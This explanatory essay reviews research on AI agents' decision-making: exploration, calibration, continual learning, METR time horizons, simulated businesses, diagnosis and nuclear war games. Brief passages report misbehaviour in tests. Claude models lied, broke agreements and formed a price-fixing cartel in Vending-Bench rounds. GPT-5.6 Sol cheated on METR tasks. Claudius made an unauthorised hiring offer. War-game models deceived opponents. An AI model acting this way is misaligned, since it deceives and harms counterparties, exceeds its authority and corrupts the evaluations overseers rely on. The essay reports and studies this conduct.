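The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities never change. It doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step, and Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly see. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and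 colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing some goals completely.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. It doesn't refute Sutton either, since he could accept it and still deny that language models succeed at a wide enough range of goals. A refund agent might meet that condition for the dozen operations in a shop's software but fall far short of it in a negotiation. Developers can also train language models directly to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does. The paper argues that earlier work concentrated almost entirely on choosing the actions.

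### Finding out what works

An agent often has to pass up a good option temporarily to find out whether another is better, which researchers call exploration. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models do this, using five buttons. One gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a plain prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then never again. The only set-up in the study that led to good exploration gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a prompt to reason step by step, and a table of each button's average reward, calculated by other software.

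Schmied and colleagues found the same weakness in Gemma 2 a year later. Given 20 buttons and 50 presses, the largest version tried only 45% of the buttons. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did nearly as well as a standard algorithm for such problems. So the model could use information about the buttons, but it didn't try enough of them on its own to get that information.

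Training on results has had mixed effects on exploration. In Schmied and colleagues' bandit experiments, it increased the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points, and a bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share further. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3-4B, which discovered 28.5% of the important places and objects in simulated environments before training on tasks and 18.8% afterwards. The results may differ because exploring early in a bandit problem earns more reward later in the same run, whereas Qwen3-4B was rewarded for finishing assigned tasks and then tested without one.

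Results from 2026 show that later models still have this problem. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple strategies beat the language models on every task, and the models often spent their remaining attempts close to the first good solution they found. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that models can also choose worse when the names of some options suggest the wrong choice. It measured regret, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five options, misleading names raised regret from 0.06 to 0.97 for Qwen3-32B, which then tried an average of 1.1 options, and from 0.09 to 0.60 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

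Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a problem closer to laboratory work. Each had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 imaginary proteins, most of which didn't work at all. The measurements were noisy, so a high reading could mean a good protein or just luck, and the models had to divide their measurements between testing new proteins and retesting old ones. The table shows the results for an artificial set of proteins, where the starting protein had a value of 6.87 and the best possible one 8.76.

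| Player | Share of measurements spent on repeats | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 |

The script repeats its best protein a fixed number of times in each round and otherwise tries small changes to it. Its advantage is modest, and Karim and Keon chose the number of repeats afterwards to favor it. On two sets of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol did at least as well as the script, though the differences are uncertain. The models that repeated too much seem to have done so because they had no new proteins to suggest. They repeated less when the researchers gave them a list of untried proteins, but a tidy summary of the models' own readings made almost no difference.

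These models had no tools, but a laboratory could let a model call a statistical program. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven chemical and biological datasets. Even with the program, the models didn't reliably beat the program working alone. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but kept choosing candidates similar to those already in the prompt. Telling them to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn about those results only through the program, the models explored much more widely. That suggests the models were trying to explore but did it badly, perhaps because the examples in the prompt led them to choose similar candidates.

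### Acting on what the model knows

Schmied and colleagues found a different failure, in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. They had the largest Gemma 2 calculate a score for each button before pressing one. In a common version, the score for a button pressed $n_i$ times in $t$ rounds, with an average payoff of $\bar r_i$, is

$$\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. After 20 rounds, a button pressed ten times with an average of 0.6 scores 1.37, and a button pressed twice with an average of 0.4 scores 2.13, so the player should press the second. Gemma 2 identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and more often chose the best of those it had already tried.

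Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small model. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 19,663 situations from simulated homes, customer service, web browsing and programming. In each situation, the systems had to choose the next action and separately answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. GPT-6.1 Sol chose a correct action 88% of the time. In 85% of its errors, it had answered all the factual questions correctly.

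The second figure is less striking given that GPT-6.1 answered all the questions correctly in 94% of situations, so most of its errors would fall there even if reading had nothing to do with acting. Its reading did help, since it chose correctly 90% of the time when it had the facts right and 70% when it had missed one. The questions may also have left out something the decision required. To rule this out, Li and colleagues built situations in which the facts fully determined the action. Some of the faster systems, which choose an action without writing out their reasoning, answered every factual question correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts. When they had to do both at once, their accuracy dropped by 20 to 45 percentage points. A short program that combined the systems' own answers chose the right action at least 96% of the time.

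Li and colleagues found a similar gap with rules. When they changed a stated policy, the systems read the change correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases. For example, if a shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14, its AI agent could quote the new period and still approve a return on day 20.

Reasoning in writing before acting brings a model's actions closer to its beliefs, but the two still don't always match. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, the same model Arghal and colleagues used, on a similar grid. They estimated the model's belief about its location from its activations, and its preferences among squares from its choices. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those estimates. The average loss fell from 0.47 when the model had to move immediately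 to 0.27 when it reasoned first. These figures are rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations, even after reasoning. A few simpler cases don't depend on such estimates, and in three of them the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. The rest of the reasoning came after the decision, so it may justify the move rather than show why the model chose it.

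### Small chances of large losses

An agent that reads a situation correctly and acts on it still has to know how sure to be. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen, so that events it calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. It ranged from 2.6% to 26.6% across the systems that Li and colleagues tested.

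How much calibration matters depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent tidying a shop's computers finds an old file that looks like a spare copy of the customer records. Deleting a spare copy saves $50. If it is the only copy, deleting it costs $20,000. The agent could also ask an employee, which costs $5 of their time and always gets the right answer. If $p$ is the probability that this is the only copy, the expected values are

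$$\text{delete: }\ 50(1-p)-20{,}000\,p\qquad\quad \text{ask first: }\ 50(1-p)-5$$

At $p=1\%$, the file is 99% likely to be a spare copy, but deleting it is worth −$150.50 on average, while asking first is worth $44.50. An agent that acts only on the most likely description would delete the file, which is the worse choice. Asking first is better whenever $p$ is above one in 4,000.

Now suppose the agent is overconfident and puts $p$ at one in 10,000 when it is really one in 100. From that estimate, it correctly calculates that deleting is worth about $48 and asking about $45, so it deletes the file. Ordinary tests would hardly detect the error, because both probabilities are close to zero. Even the lowest calibration error in Li and colleagues' study, 2.6%, is about 100 times the one-in-4,000 threshold between deleting and asking. The theorem about world models also gives its weakest guarantees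 for rare events.

Training can also fail to teach an agent that some mistakes are much worse than others. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in τ-bench, an agent gets the same 0 for returning the wrong water bottle as for destroying the customer records. Developers can set larger penalties for worse outcomes, but they have to anticipate those outcomes.

A well-calibrated agent also has to revise its beliefs by the right amount. If it could predict that new evidence would make it more confident, it should already be more confident, so the direction of its revisions should be unpredictable. Akke and colleagues tracked the beliefs their five models expressed during the chemistry experiments and found that high beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise. A system that overreacts to each new result and then corrects itself shows this pattern. It appeared in every model and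 on every dataset where they could measure beliefs.

### Learning on the job

Nobody can give an agent accurate probabilities for everything it might meet. Richens and colleagues conclude that where people can't learn how a domain works in advance, an agent will have to learn while it acts. Sutton thinks this applies to nearly every domain. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. They argue that an agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and that the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. Sutton objects that a language model talks to people all day and "the weights never change".

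Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, have called for an "era of experience", in which an agent receives a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and learns to act so as to increase the rewards. Sutton told Patel that the agent's knowledge would consist of claims about that stream, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action. The agent could test these claims against what happened next and keep learning for as long as it ran. Unlike human writing, experience is not limited in supply. Their best example is AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which learned without human games. But AlphaZero practised in a perfect simulator of the game, and no such simulator exists for a shop's customers.

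Patel agreed that language models lack learning on the job, but saw no reason to abandon them to get it. He said models can already change approach within a conversation, as when one detects that its method for a math problem is wrong and starts again. One of the hosts of Sutton's other interview pointed out that assistants also store memories about their users. Both are examples of learning, if learning means doing better because of what has happened. But what a model learns this way is lost when the text is gone, unless something saves it.

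Written notes can preserve much of what a model learns from its work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) kept the models' weights fixed and turned each completed task into written rules that the agent could look up later. The success rates of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 rose as the notes accumulated, and stayed flat without them. Each model also improved when given the other's notes, so what they had learned was stored in the notes rather than in either network.

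Notes can also preserve mistakes. If a refund fails during a brief fault at the bank, an agent might write down that this type of card never works and turn customers away for months. To prevent this, *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent use a new rule immediately in the current task but keeps it for future tasks only after further checks. The chemistry results also suggest that a longer record in the prompt can make a model explore less.

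The other approach is to change the weights. Researchers have long worried that this could cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that updating the weights during use caused less forgetting than learning through the prompt and helped more with later tasks, but tested this on only one adversarial task. The researchers reused stored experiences several times because an agent can't repeat a conversation with a real customer to try another reply.

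According to *Sleep-Time Training* (2026), agents succeed so rarely on the hard parts of their work that rewarding their successes teaches them almost nothing. Its method instead trains the agent between the user's sessions. A second model works out how the agent could have completed the day's tasks, checks these solutions in the environment and trains the agent on them. It then finds the first step where each failed attempt went wrong and trains the agent to prefer a corrected version. The improvement lasted over several nights of this training and carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

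The corrections matter because of the error with the two boxes. Ortega and colleagues warned that training a model to predict its own past output would only confirm its delusions, since its guesses would be treated as an expert's. An agent trained every night to imitate its own transcripts would become more likely to repeat whatever it already did.

Most deployed agents still have fixed weights, as *Sleep-Time Training* acknowledges. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) points out that the usual tests measure skill on fixed tasks, not whether a system grows more competent as conditions change, which it calls critical for practical use. Fixed weights do have one advantage for consequential decisions. A shop that tests a refund agent in March can expect the same network to handle refunds in June, while an agent that retrains every night would need retesting after each update.

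## How well do AI systems decide when the results matter?

An agent can process a refund in a few steps, but running a whole shop takes thousands. If an agent has a chance $p$ of getting each step right, its chance of getting all $n$ steps right is $p^n$. With a 99% chance at each step, it would complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, it would do so about 90% of the time.

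These figures change a great deal if the agent can notice its mistakes. Let $e$ be the chance of a mistake at each step, $c$ the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs, and $f$ the chance that it spoils a correct step by "repairing" it. The chance of completing the task is then

$$P=\big(1-e(1-c)-(1-e)f\big)^n$$

Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps. If it repairs 90% of them and never introduces errors into correct steps, it completes 100 steps successfully about 90% of the time. If it also introduces an error into one correct step in 200, its success rate falls to 55%. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as sending money to the wrong person. If mistakes would be permanent on 20 of the 100 steps, an agent that repairs 90% of its other mistakes and introduces no new ones succeeds 75% of the time. It can avoid some of these failures by checking before it acts.

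The formula assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, but real failures cluster. GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of the shop tasks in τ-bench. If its failures had been independent, it would have done so on only 2%. It evidently completed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and retrying does little to help with the tasks it almost never completes.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

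METR measures the length of task that agents can complete, and counts length in human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

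$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h_{50}$ is the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, at which the agent should succeed four times out of five, is $h_{50}\times 4^{-1/k}$. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

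Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the following values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

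Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the intervals overlap. The 50% horizon is useful when failed attempts can be thrown away, but the 80% horizon is more relevant when someone has to live with the result. Even an 80% success rate is low for many decisions. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 implies about one failure in 20 on tasks that take a person five minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

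In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considered an agent whose chance of failing is the same for each minute a task would take a human. This is another form of the $p^n$ rule. The agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for the models in the table the fraction is between a tenth and a quarter. These models fail at more short tasks than the rule predicts and succeed at more long ones. Differences between tasks are one likely reason. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

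The exact figures are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, because the standard curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while their doubling time changed by less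 than 10%.

Cheating distorts the measurement further. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Metavert reports a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

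METR published the newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is the 50% horizon, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has held, the same models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about four to ten hours. Most human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people are willing to spend weeks on a timed task.

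### Work without an answer key

A program can score most of METR's older tasks, but much professional work can't be scored this way. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, it had rated every model clearly below the bar.

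AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do the work their own staff give them, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the fullest account so far. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models). By this measure, their 50% horizon on everyday research, meaning the length of task they complete half the time, is a few hours at most.

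*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, according to Faisal. The forecasts for comparable models were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap may come from the forecasts, which estimate a model's horizon from its score on a general index of capability, and part may come from the tasks. Suppose 15% of staff requests are impossible or too vague to carry out. An agent would have to complete 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon could be a few minutes even if it handled most long requests well. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument, but a manager who hands out such requests still gets the lower success rate.

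*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

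The models tended to stay with their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and fail to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the formula for long tasks, these habits lower $c$, the share of mistakes that the agent repairs. More time to revise won't help much if a model already prefers its weak draft to a stronger one. The same preference makes a model a poor judge of work by copies of itself, and many companies now use such copies to check the output of agents. Epoch's tasks come from one small research group with particular standards, so the scores may not apply to other workplaces.

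The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index covers a broader sample of work, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

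### Running a shop

Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, tests how well an agent makes the many small decisions involved in running a business, where the result is easy to measure. The agent runs a vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices, writing to suppliers and paying a daily fee. In the first version, released in early 2025, agents often managed well for months of simulated time and then collapsed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* recounts how Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business when profits fell, mistook the continuing daily fee for cybercrime and emailed the FBI. Feedback that should have corrected the mistake reinforced it, because each new charge looked like further evidence of theft.

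The current version of the vending machine benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Each model's score is its average over five runs. In a competitive version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reports that in one round Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that Claude also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

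In a round Andon Labs published in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other two, and lied to suppliers.

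These agents no longer lose track of the business, and they are effective at increasing their balance. But the score measures only money. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States, and a real supplier who caught a customer lying might stop delivering. If the simulation had included courts and suppliers who remembered past dealings, Claude Opus 5 might have behaved better, or it might have finished with less money.

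Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested a model's decisions in a real shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4, and later 4.5, for the second phase, which it described that December. It also gave Claudius a customer-tracking system, a browser for checking prices, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person saw every purchase first. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business added machines in New York and London.

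Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Checking first also suits long tasks, where an early mistake can affect every later step.

Adding a manager worked less well. A second agent, named Seymour Cash, set targets and had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic says both ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. In terms of the formula, a checker that makes the same mistakes as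 the worker corrects few of them. A third agent, which only made custom clothing and gifts, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to its separate role.

Both agents were also ready to agree when an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to make the offer. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a man named Mihir was now the chief executive. Anthropic later let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* run the same tests, and they also found ways to get things for free.

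Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made Claudius decide like a friend who wants to be nice. Claude Opus 5 was ruthless in the simulation. Training may explain the difference, since Opus 5 is a later model, but the situation may too. Opus 5 competed against rival businesses and was scored on its bank balance, whereas Claudius dealt with customers who asked for favours.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

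Microsoft reported the strongest comparison with professionals in October 2026, in a study in *Science* and a post, *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They started with little information and had to ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

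*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks for errors. OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed about 79% of the journal's cases without the panel, and 85.5% with the panel in its best arrangement. So most of the ability came from the model itself, and organised self-criticism added a little. Seymour Cash was not assigned to act as a critic, which may be one reason it helped less.

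The emergency cases matter more than the journal's for judging everyday use. Doctors publish a case in the journal because it is unusual, and every published case has an answer. In a clinic, most people with a headache have nothing serious. If one in 10,000 of them has a rare disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, testing everyone would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. A system that suspects rare diseases will do well on the journal's cases but could do harm in a clinic by ordering unnecessary tests and treatments.

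Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes medicine hard. Real patients may forget a symptom, hide how much they drink or misunderstand a question. In the 2025 study, a language model answered questions from the case file and made up plausible results for any test the original doctors had not ordered. In a simulated case, nobody has to examine the patient's abdomen, decide whether to wait a day, or notice that the treatment isn't working. The physicians also lacked some of their usual help, since a generalist stuck on a very hard case would call a specialist.

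The score counts all wrong diagnoses equally, although mistaking one virus for another is usually harmless and sending home a patient who is having a heart attack can be fatal. A system could therefore make fewer mistakes than physicians and still cause more deaths, if more of its mistakes were dangerous. The results are strong evidence that MAI-DxO can choose informative questions and tests and combine the answers. A hospital would still need a trial that measured deaths, delays and unnecessary treatment in real patients.

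### Nuclear crises without a war

Nobody can test AI decisions about nuclear war in a real one, so the evidence comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another as the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

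At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out strategic attacks occurred, but rarely. No model surrendered or made a real concession, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models also deceived one another, for example by announcing restraint before an attack.

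In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost. When Payne told the models that the game would end on a certain turn, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won most of its games. This comparison is informative because the model and the task stayed the same. An evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious.

The 95% figure measures how the models played a game, not how often they would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The game rewarded winning, no lives were at stake, and the models could probably tell that it was a game. They may have imitated the leaders in war games and thrillers, where crises usually get worse. People also take risks in games that they would not take in life. Comparing the models with human players would separate the effects of the game from those of the models. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues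 compared older models with more than a hundred national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed in their overall responses but differed significantly in particular actions.

A simulation can still show which options a model considers, how it responds to a deadline or a threat, and whether its actions match what it announces. A model may not behave better in a real crisis, because it may not realize that the crisis is real. In Anthropic's security incidents, agents attacked real companies while writing that they were in a simulation. A model advising on a real crisis might make the same mistake and recommend what it had recommended in exercises.

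### Why systems do better in some domains

The domains differ in how good the feedback is, whether one can undo a mistake, and how clear the goal is.

| Domain | Feedback | Can one undo a mistake? | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's older software tasks | Tests, often within minutes | Usually | Clear |
| Epoch AI's research tasks | A colleague's judgment, after the work is done | Usually, before publication | Partly a matter of taste |
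| Simulated vending business | Sales and a balance every day | Mostly, by changing prices or stock | Clear |
| Anthropic's office shop | Sales, plus claims by customers that may be false | Partly | Profit, in tension with pleasing people |
| Simulated diagnosis | Test results at once, the right answer only at the end | Yes, since nobody receives treatment | Clear |
| Simulated nuclear crisis | The opponent's next move | Not within the game | Winning, with no agreed limit on the cost |

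The evidence best supports feedback as an explanation. In training, a program that checks answers can supply millions of rewards, and during a task, the agent can test its work and fix it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies have trained their models hardest. METR also found that agents' results on software work drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between software and philosophy would be, because the kind of work stays the same. In the office shop, much the same agents did better once they had to look up a price before quoting it.

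Feedback can't explain everything, though. OpenAI's agents fail at most complex inference programming, even though engineers can run such code and measure its speed. The difficulty of the task, missing context and the time each test takes must also matter. And good feedback doesn't help a system that misreads it, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the daily fee, or that stops looking for better options too early, as models often do in experiments on exploration.

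The effect of a clear goal is harder to isolate because most tasks with clear goals are also ones that software can score. Vending-Bench and Project Vend come closest to a comparison, and they suggest that having a single number to maximise helps an agent stay on task. But the agents that raised that number most effectively also broke agreements, and GPT-5.2 won more of its crises by using more force. A clear goal makes it easier to score well, but a high score reflects good decisions only if the goal includes everything that matters.

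Reversibility is the least supported explanation of where systems succeed. A draft report is as easy to revise as a draft program, yet the models did worse on Epoch's reports than on METR's programs. Reversibility does, however, determine how serious a failure is. Claudius could raise the price of a tungsten cube the next day, while the commanders who relied on Maven could not undo a missile strike. Almost all the evidence about high-stakes decisions comes from settings in which nothing was at stake, so it can't show whether agents take more care when a mistake would be permanent. Researchers could test this safely by giving agents the same task in two copies of a shop's software, one with a working undo command and one without, and counting how often the agents check before they act.
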